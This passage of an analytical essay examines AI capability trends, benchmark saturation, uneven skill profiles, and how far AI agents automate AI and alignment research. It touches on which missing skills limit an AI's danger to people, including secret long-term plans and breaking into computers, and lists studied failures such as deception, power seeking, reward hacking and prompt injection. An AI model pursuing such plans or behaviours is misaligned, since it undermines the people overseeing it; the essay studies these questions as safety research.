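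The faster progress may not extend to every kind of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had just one year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But it warned that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up where checking is harder, as in much of alignment research.

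### What the index can hide

*General capability*, a critique of such scales, compares the ECI to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the size of each step depends on the statistical model. A trend that looks straight on the ECI might look curved on another reasonable scale.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's own estimate. But both measures give a lot of weight to programming, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

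The choice of benchmarks can also change how fast AI seems to improve. The company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar index. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1, only 0.3 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and came fourth. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 53 for Astra, 6 points above Sol and tied for first place.

### One general ability or several

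If scores rise together across many tasks, a single general ability may be responsible. Researchers can test this by measuring how much of the variation in scores one factor explains.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that one factor wasn't enough. The researchers put people on the same scale as models, at levels ranging from the average person to committees of experts. But most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single scale can put both in the right order. Four separate scales predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than one did:

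- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning.** The best models are above every human level, and the models on this scale have been since 2023. The tests mostly reward knowing facts from a whole field, however. On one chemistry test, people with a relevant doctorate scored 43 percent and the best model 81 percent.
- **Long computer tasks.** The best models reached the level of a skilled generalist around August 2026. If the trend continues, they will pass a committee of experts by mid-2027.
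- **Abstract puzzles.** The best models are probably better than the average person but worse than experts. On the current trend they will pass the top human performers by mid-2028.
- **Older question-answering tests.** People are ahead, but only of older models, since nobody has run these tests on the newest ones.

On long computer tasks, which resemble a job more than the other three do, AI now seems to be within the human range. But under the forecast, it will take less than a year to go from the level of a skilled generalist to that of a committee of experts. All of these dates are rough, because the researchers had scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and very few human results on long tasks. In four of their ten runs, the best models were still below the average person at puzzles.

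Even a strong common factor would not show that AI reaches human level at many tasks at the same time. In Epoch's formula, one number determines a model's expected score on every benchmark, so a single factor explains all the systematic differences between models. But benchmarks differ in difficulty, so models pass them at different times. Even if one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores, AI could rise above the human range on some tasks before reaching it on others.

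### How quickly models mastered single benchmarks

One of the fastest recent rises in scores was on FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 research-level problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Vellum, which reproduces OpenAI's figures, gives 87.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 73.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.

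The first and last scores in this rise come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain much of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5 percent of the full set would still have solved only about 9 percent of the valid problems. A larger problem is that nobody knows the range of human scores on this test. Few mathematicians could solve many problems outside their own speciality, so AI may have passed most individuals long before it reached 97.6 percent.

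SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 problems, the best score rose from about a third in August 2024 to just over 80 percent in November 2025. OpenAI later examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 percent had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Because faulty tests lower scores and training on the problems raises them, the last part of the rise is hard to interpret.

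Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields. The best models scored below 10 percent when the exam came out in January 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 65 percent with tools, according to noze. GPT-6 Astra, the best model at FrontierMath, scored only 57.2 percent on this exam. The research organisation FutureHouse found that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, so a perfect score would not mean perfect knowledge.

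Models can also score well on a benchmark without mastering the skill it is meant to test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software, but 39 percent when the test used only flaws from the previous three months.

Benchmark scores can rise this quickly even when the index rises steadily. In Epoch AI's formula, going from 20 to 80 percent on a benchmark takes about 2.8/α points of ECI, where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives a slope of 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. If ECI rises 14 points a year, the improvement takes 11 months on ARC-AGI (13 points) and two and a half years on WeirdML (35 points). At the same pace, FrontierMath Tier 4 would need a steep slope of about 0.4 to go from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months.

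### Twenty tasks and one average

An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose there are 20 tasks and AI enters the human range on a new one every six months, reaching the last nine and a half years after the first. The score on each task is 0 before AI enters the human range, rises steadily while AI is within it, and is 100 after AI leaves it.

If each crossing takes six months, AI is in the human range on one task at a time, and the average score rises by 10 points a year for ten years. If each crossing takes three years, AI is in the human range on six tasks at a time for most of the decade, but each score rises a sixth as fast, so the average still rises by 10 points a year.

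If the slow crossings start 15 months before the fast ones, the two averages are exactly equal for seven and a half years. The table compares the two cases shortly after the fifth year, when both averages are about 51.

| Tasks on which AI is | Six-month crossings | Three-year crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the human range | 10 | 7 |
| Within the human range | 1 | 6 |
| Below the human range | 9 | 7 |

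We therefore can't tell from a smooth index whether AI crosses the human range quickly or slowly on each task. The index is evidence against a sudden jump in every skill at once, at least so far. In either case, AI is never at human level in all 20 tasks at the same time, because that would require each crossing to last more than nine and a half years.

The difference could still matter for alignment research. If each crossing takes three years, people would be roughly as good as the AI at six tasks at a time and could judge its work on them from experience. If each takes six months, there would be only one such task at a time, and people would soon need other checks for that one too.

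To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need separate results for each task. They would have to test weak, ordinary and excellent people under the same conditions, then test every generation of models, including those that fail. The results would show when AI entered and left the human range on each task, and how many tasks were in that range at any given time.

They should also choose the tasks before seeing how models perform, because benchmark designers tend to drop tasks that current models have already mastered. Results for individual questions would also help, because a benchmark score is itself an average. The score on a 2,500-question exam could rise slowly even if models suddenly became able to answer one small group of questions after another.

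### If language models are not the systems that matter

Those who expect a fast takeoff can accept all of this and still argue, as Byrnes does, that a different kind of AI will become superintelligent first. According to Pope, Yudkowsky also doubted that the methods of 2023 would be enough, but thought the money flowing into AI might pay for the discovery of a much better method that ended the world shortly afterwards.

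Pope answered that researchers had already tried many methods that sound alarming, such as networks that edit their own weights and networks that learn how to train other networks and then train themselves. Most worked badly, and those that worked well were usually compatible with existing ways of training and aligning models. Reasoning models, which came after he wrote, fit this pattern too. But his list can only include ideas that people have tried, and Byrnes expects the decisive one to be something nobody has discovered yet.

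Five years without a new kind of AI would be weak evidence against that prediction, because someone who gives it a 10 percent chance of arriving each year should expect to wait at least that long 59 percent of the time. The way it arrives would be better evidence. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have little practical use until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, so he would be wrong if it sold widely for several years while it was still mediocre. He would also be wrong about language models if they became superintelligent.

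A sudden advance might show up in the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect rapid acceleration, which some people expect once AI automates its own development. On Epoch AI's trend, a record model released at the start of 2027 would score about 170, with a 90 percent chance of a score between 166 and 176. A score of 190 would be strong evidence against smooth progress. The index could miss a larger jump, however, because Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent. A model that suddenly mastered almost every benchmark would get no rating until Epoch added harder ones.

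## Superhuman skills that arrive before the weakest skill reaches human level

In 2024, the best language models could answer about half the questions on a test of doctoral-level science but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Helen Toner used this example in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* to explain why people call AI jagged. A model may do one task easily and fail at another that seems about equally hard to a person. A system has a jagged profile if some of its abilities are far above human level and others are below it.

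### The consultants

Toner traces the term to a 2023 study co-written by Ethan Mollick, and says Karpathy helped popularise it. In the study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and their colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing prompts.

One group had 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, such as coming up with ideas for a new shoe. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 percent better. Another group used spreadsheets and interview notes to advise a company, a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on this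 task than those without it.

The study included only one task chosen to be too hard for GPT-4, so it can't show how common such tasks are, and today's models are much better. But it found a problem that average scores don't show. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues, a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

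### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of data on human mental tests. The test covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, so AGI would score 100.

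| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model could learn something in one session and remember it in a later one, so both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Both also scored zero out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, or made-up facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score.

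Each ability's score stops at 10, the level of an educated adult, so the test can't measure how far AI exceeds that level. GPT-5 scores 9 for general knowledge, although *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) says that such models know far more than any human. AI's real profile is therefore more jagged than the table shows.

The total also depends on choices that the theory doesn't determine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the scorers decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how much each ability counts and what kinds of memory a model may use. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system could score 90 and still be severely limited by its lack of long-term memory.

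Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore changes how the scores combine. If *s*ᵢ is a model's score on one of *n* abilities, as a percentage, the combined score is

((1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ^*p*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and strengths can make up for weaknesses. A lower *p* gives the weak abilities more weight. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. But some of these results depend heavily on the tiny number he substitutes for a score of zero. At *p* = 0, GPT-5 gets 16 percent, but it would get about 39 percent if he replaced its zero for memory with 1 percent.

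Later scores would show whether the gaps are closing, but in August 2026 the project's page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relied on the original scores.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far AI is above or below people. The researchers would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same unpublished tasks, then work out what percentage of people each system beats on each of ten faculties. So far they have shown profiles only of imaginary systems. They say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). Beating 99 percent of adults does not make someone a good researcher, so the sample would need to include many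 scientists to show whether AI is within the human range for research.

### From 0.5 percent to 99.9 percent

The ARC Prize Foundation looks for weak skills by designing puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. In its ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the solver must work out the rule behind a few abstract pictures. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no training solved each task. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.1 scored 17.6 percent in late 2025 and that its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2 percent. By November 2026, the best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8 percent.

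ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether an AI can explore unfamiliar games, work out their rules and goals, and plan its actions without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5 percent when the benchmark was released. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

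Astra got that score with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. It still scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so keeping track of earlier steps helped more than thinking longer about each one.

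OpenAI had found something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining reasoning and compressing the history tripled Sol's scores. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

The standard harness compares companies' models more fairly because it treats them all alike. But the adapter may be fairer for comparing AI with people, who can remember their reasoning between moves. Much of what looked like a missing skill was a memory problem that could be fixed without a new model.

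The best AI therefore went from almost complete failure to roughly human performance in less than six months. This shows how quickly a weak skill can improve, but not how long this one had been weak. Earlier models were presumably no better at unfamiliar games, but nobody had tested them on this benchmark. A public benchmark also gives companies a target and a reason to spend money on reaching it, so weaknesses that nobody knows how to measure could last much longer.

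The skill has not spread to every model either. In October, according to ARC Prize, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8 percent on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which a model has to explore, so getting good at the puzzles evidently does not make a model good at the games.

### Why some skills lag

Hendrycks and colleagues think models are strongest where they have a huge amount of training data, as in general knowledge, writing and mathematics. Toner also points to the lack of verifiable rewards in fields such as business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a plan was good.

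A third cause is that models stop learning when their training ends. chrhenning explains in *Continual Learning* that a deployed model cannot update its own weights, so developers have to put relevant information into its prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. ARC-AGI-3 does not test this, since it requires remembering a game rather than a months-long project.

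Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures of vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the puzzles as text. Models also did much worse on enlarged versions of ARC puzzles with the same logic.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that models lack metacognition. A person who is mediocre at each step of a job can still finish it by noticing and correcting mistakes, while a model that is better at each step may let its errors build up.

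These explanations are unproven. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* listed memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as possible missing functions, but admitted to not knowing why current systems fell short of AGI.

### Whether profiles are becoming more even

The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 don't clearly show whether the gap between strong and weak abilities is closing. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 on only one. But the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, so the strong and weak abilities were slightly further apart. Since scores can't go above 10, the real gap may have grown more.

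Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fill most of the remaining gaps. On a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, compared with a human average of 88.9 percent. They think long-term memory needs a breakthrough, but one no larger than the invention of reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model with a total score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

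Toner thinks AI may stay jagged for longer. Besides the difficulty of checking some work, she gives three reasons:

- Some jobs depend on information that is hard to put into a prompt. A colleague who manages grants has to know which documents are out of date and which people to ask for an exception.
- In some jobs, other people are trying to make the AI fail. A scientist using AI doesn't face this problem, but an army does.
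- Many tasks that seem purely mental depend on physical experience. Toner doubts that an AI could advise her husband, a chemist, as well as a colleague with decades of practice in the laboratory.

People who expect jaggedness to disappear often reply that AI will automate AI research and then fix its own weaknesses. Toner accepts that this may happen, and that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. Her argument is about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

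Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 does little to refute her. The games are entirely digital, a program can score them, and no opponent tries to trick the player, so none of her reasons for expecting weaknesses to last applies. METR's finding that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding supports her more directly. But *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) says systematic study of jaggedness is still at an early stage, and nobody has tracked the same broad set of skills through enough generations of models to settle the question.

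### What a missing skill costs

Suppose AI makes 90 percent of a job instant, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and people must do the rest at their old pace. The job still takes a tenth as long as before, so it goes at most ten times faster. If AI does a share *a* of the job *s* times as fast as people, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*).

When *a* is 90 percent, an AI that works ten times as fast as people speeds up the job 5.3 times, and one that works a hundred times as fast speeds it up 9.2 times. Beyond that, improving the skills AI already has makes hardly any difference.

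Checking an AI's work can take as long as doing the part it can't do. If the AI does its share instantly but people have to check all of it, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the speed-up falls from 10 times to 5.3 times. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on a task it was unsuited to show why people might have to check everything.

The limit disappears when AI acquires the missing skill. If the AI that works a hundred times as fast learns to do the last tenth at the same speed, the speedup for the whole job rises from 9.2 times to 100 times. This is a problem for Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect, because the pace of research could jump elevenfold even if every skill improved gradually.

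The jump would be smaller if AI took over the last tenth piece by piece. The speed-up would be 17-fold when AI could do 95 percent of the job, and 50-fold at 99 percent. A company could also hire more people for the remaining work, or reorganise the job to depend less on the missing skill. The calculation assumes that people can do their part separately. If every step depends on the missing skill, AI may save much less time.

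### Which skill is missing

When one skill reaches human level late, the others have time to get far ahead. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics and writing in August 2025. Khoja's median forecast is that AI will reach a total of 95 at the end of 2028, 40 months later. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double ten times in that period, and AI could complete tasks about a thousand times as long. That is a long extrapolation, but it shows why MIRI expects an AI with no major weaknesses to be well outside the human range.

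Until then, however, the AI might be useful for alignment research and still lack a skill it would need to overpower people. How much this helps depends on which skill is missing. The table gives some plausible cases.

| Missing skill | Cost to alignment research | Limit on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Handling physical objects | Small, because researchers do most of the work on computers | AI needs people to build and repair its hardware |
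| Learning over weeks or months | AI has to relearn a project in each session | Long secret plans are harder, unless AI can leave itself notes |
| Noticing its own mistakes | People have to check more of the work | AI is more likely to give itself away |
| Judging arguments that no program can check | People have to choose directions and assess safety claims | Small, because AI could still break into computers or help build stronger AI |

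If AI is to help with alignment research, physical skill is the best skill for it to lack, and judgement is probably the worst. An AI that couldn't handle objects could do nearly all of an alignment researcher's work while still depending on people to keep it running. It could still do harm by persuading or paying people to act for it.

An AI without good judgement could become dangerous while people still had to do the hardest part of alignment themselves. A program can check whether an attack on a computer system worked, so developers can train AI intensively to carry out such attacks. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, which tests this skill, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If checkable skills like this one keep arriving before judgement, the period before the last skill reaches human level could bring mostly danger rather than useful help.

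For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, advises governments to watch for particular abilities rather than wait for AGI. It names sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that AI able to cause a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could come before AGI.

Developers can partly influence the order in which AI gains skills. Toner argues that if AI remains jagged, people should work hard on automating alignment research now, so that it becomes one of AI's stronger skills. If they expected every skill to improve together, they could reasonably wait for better models.

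It would be unwise to rely on a missing skill as a safeguard for long. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when only the surrounding software changed. If an AI is safe only because it can't remember its plans, someone could remove that safeguard by giving it a better memory, without training a new model.

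## Whether research ability arrives as one package

An AI can be good at code and poor at judgement only if the two are separate abilities. In Yudkowsky's model, general ability has little visible effect until there is enough of it, which suggests that the abilities that matter most in research arrive together. AI could then gain all of them within a short time and pass the best human researchers soon after it became a real researcher. If research is instead a set of separate skills, AI will acquire them one by one, and people can use it for the skills it has while they do the rest themselves.

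### What each assumption predicts

Someone who thinks research rests on one ability can still accept that AI already writes code and runs experiments. They can regard these as shallow skills that a model learns from huge numbers of examples, and think the essential ability is judging which question is worth asking or when to abandon an idea. On this view, AI should take over more and more routine work without getting much better at whole projects. Its remaining failures should have a common cause and disappear at about the same time, and research should speed up only modestly until they do.

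If research is a bundle of separate skills, AI's judgement should also improve gradually, and faster for some kinds of decision than for others. Each improvement should let people hand over a little more of the work, and research should speed up noticeably while people are still directing it.

Under either assumption, AI could be superhuman at some parts of research and poor at others, so finding such a mixture doesn't show which assumption is correct. Better evidence would be whether the weak parts improve separately, and how much AI can contribute before they do.

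Epoch AI has described the work of an AI company as a bundle of tasks. Its first attempt at a list has over sixty tasks in six categories. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how far Epoch thinks current AI automates it. Readers can use the list to track automation task by task, but it can't show that the tasks are independent. If the same missing ability holds back thirty of them, their ratings will rise together once AI gains it.

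### Research tasks with a score

In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents found quick improvements and then got stuck.

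More recent models have gone far beyond a day of human work on at least one task of this kind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives every new model. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

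In 11 months, Claude went from slightly less than the speed-up a skilled person achieves in a day of work to 13 times that speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that a 52-fold speed-up on this test doesn't mean real training runs 52 times faster. The human figure covers less than a day, and nobody has reported what an outstanding engineer could do in a month, so the test doesn't give an exit date in the strict sense.

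In Anthropic's April alignment experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. This work was also scored, by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

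The agents chose their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which is why Anthropic calls this project open-ended, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The agents also had roughly ten times as many working hours as two people have in a week. The extra hours hardly matter if they are cheap, but they make the result better evidence of what a company can buy than of how good a researcher Claude is.

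### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's role in its research as a whole, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 percent in March. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

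This rise could reflect steady improvement rather than the sudden arrival of a new ability, because the measure counts only the tasks above a threshold. If many tasks were just below AL4 in the spring, a moderate improvement would have carried them over it. At least 64 percent of the work was still at AL3 in August, so the share could jump again in the same way.

The 26 percent figure can also make Claude look closer to replacing researchers than it is. Someone still has to write the high-level prompt, and deciding what to put in it may require most of the judgement. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so errors in how Claude judges its own work could affect the result. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its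 staff, which might let them check such figures in future.

OpenAI's measurements of the "automated research intern" it announced in September show more directly how much help AI still needs. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours, so the success rate on such tasks reflects a good deal of human work. This still fits the bundle view, since an assistant that needs help on every second task can save a lot of time.

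In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" between 0 and 20 percent of their work, and they estimated that AI made them 50 percent more productive.

Anthropic thought the fourfold estimate was somewhat too high. METR (2026) had more serious doubts about another staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, because of how the questions were framed, and because people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. Most of these doubts apply to any poll that asks people how productive AI makes them.

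Even if people get four times as much done, AI won't necessarily improve four times as fast. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster. Progress can speed up much less than labour because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to that limit.

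A near doubling while people still direct the work is hard to reconcile with the prediction that partly automated research will be only modestly useful. METR raised a related objection to the February report, that its argument missed the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. Anyone who thinks of research as a single package could easily miss this too, because they would be watching for AI that can do all of it.

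### Two questions without a score

Most of these measurements give AI a goal and a way to tell how close it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a goal but no way to measure their progress. They chose two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's incoming data no longer resemble the data it was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on graphics processors. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote, as they would for the conference.

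Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so these AI researchers had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance had been 30 percent.

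The agents started well, with first ideas that resembled the authors' early approaches, but they gave these up after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unused.

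Kirgis and colleagues list five kinds of failure:

- poor judgement of what makes research worth publishing
- uncreative responses to flaws in the research design
- failure to go back and try a different approach
- poor use of time and money
- forgetting or ignoring instructions

These five problems could be separate missing skills or effects of one missing ability. An agent that could recognize that its project was failing would probably have spent more of its budget, started again and taken the reviews more seriously. The study's contributors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others think the agents committed to a belief too early.

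Other results suggest that an AI can have some research skills without others. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the agents reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse, but made the same strategic mistakes, so reasoning improved only part of the work. When Kirgis and colleagues gave one question to GPT-5.6 Sol, it repeated most of the failures, but it found a real dataset, whereas Claude had mostly used artificial changes to the data. It also spent its entire model budget in just over two days, the opposite of Claude's mistake. AI reviewers could recognise problems that the agents could not solve. However, they rejected nearly everything, and since both final papers were bad, it is unclear whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

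Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they say this could have influenced the design and interpretation. A fault in the study's software also made one agent lose its accumulated context 14 times and the other five times. But the reviews were so negative that a small bias in grading would not have changed the verdict. The run with GPT-5.6 Sol also used different software.

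Anthropic has tested a much smaller piece of judgement, choosing the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, gave a better answer than the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

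A gain of 13 percentage points in five months fits the view that judgement improves by degrees. It doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic selected moments when the researchers had made a poor choice. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, models beat it only about 20 percent of the time. Claude also didn't have to decide whether the whole investigation was worth pursuing, which is closer to what the agents in the NeurIPS study failed at.

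### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the study closest to the question of bootstrapping. It includes the August experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected a stronger model. In the main part of the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in much smaller open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

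| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
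| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the work went as follows:

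1. Four agents surveyed earlier research, and five others then worked in parallel on the failure.
2. Each of the five proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the model on the answers of a stronger one.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.
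5. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

If a model goes from 40 to 70 percent, the method has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero. A method also fails if it makes the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

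The agents' scores rose on all ten failures. In each case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

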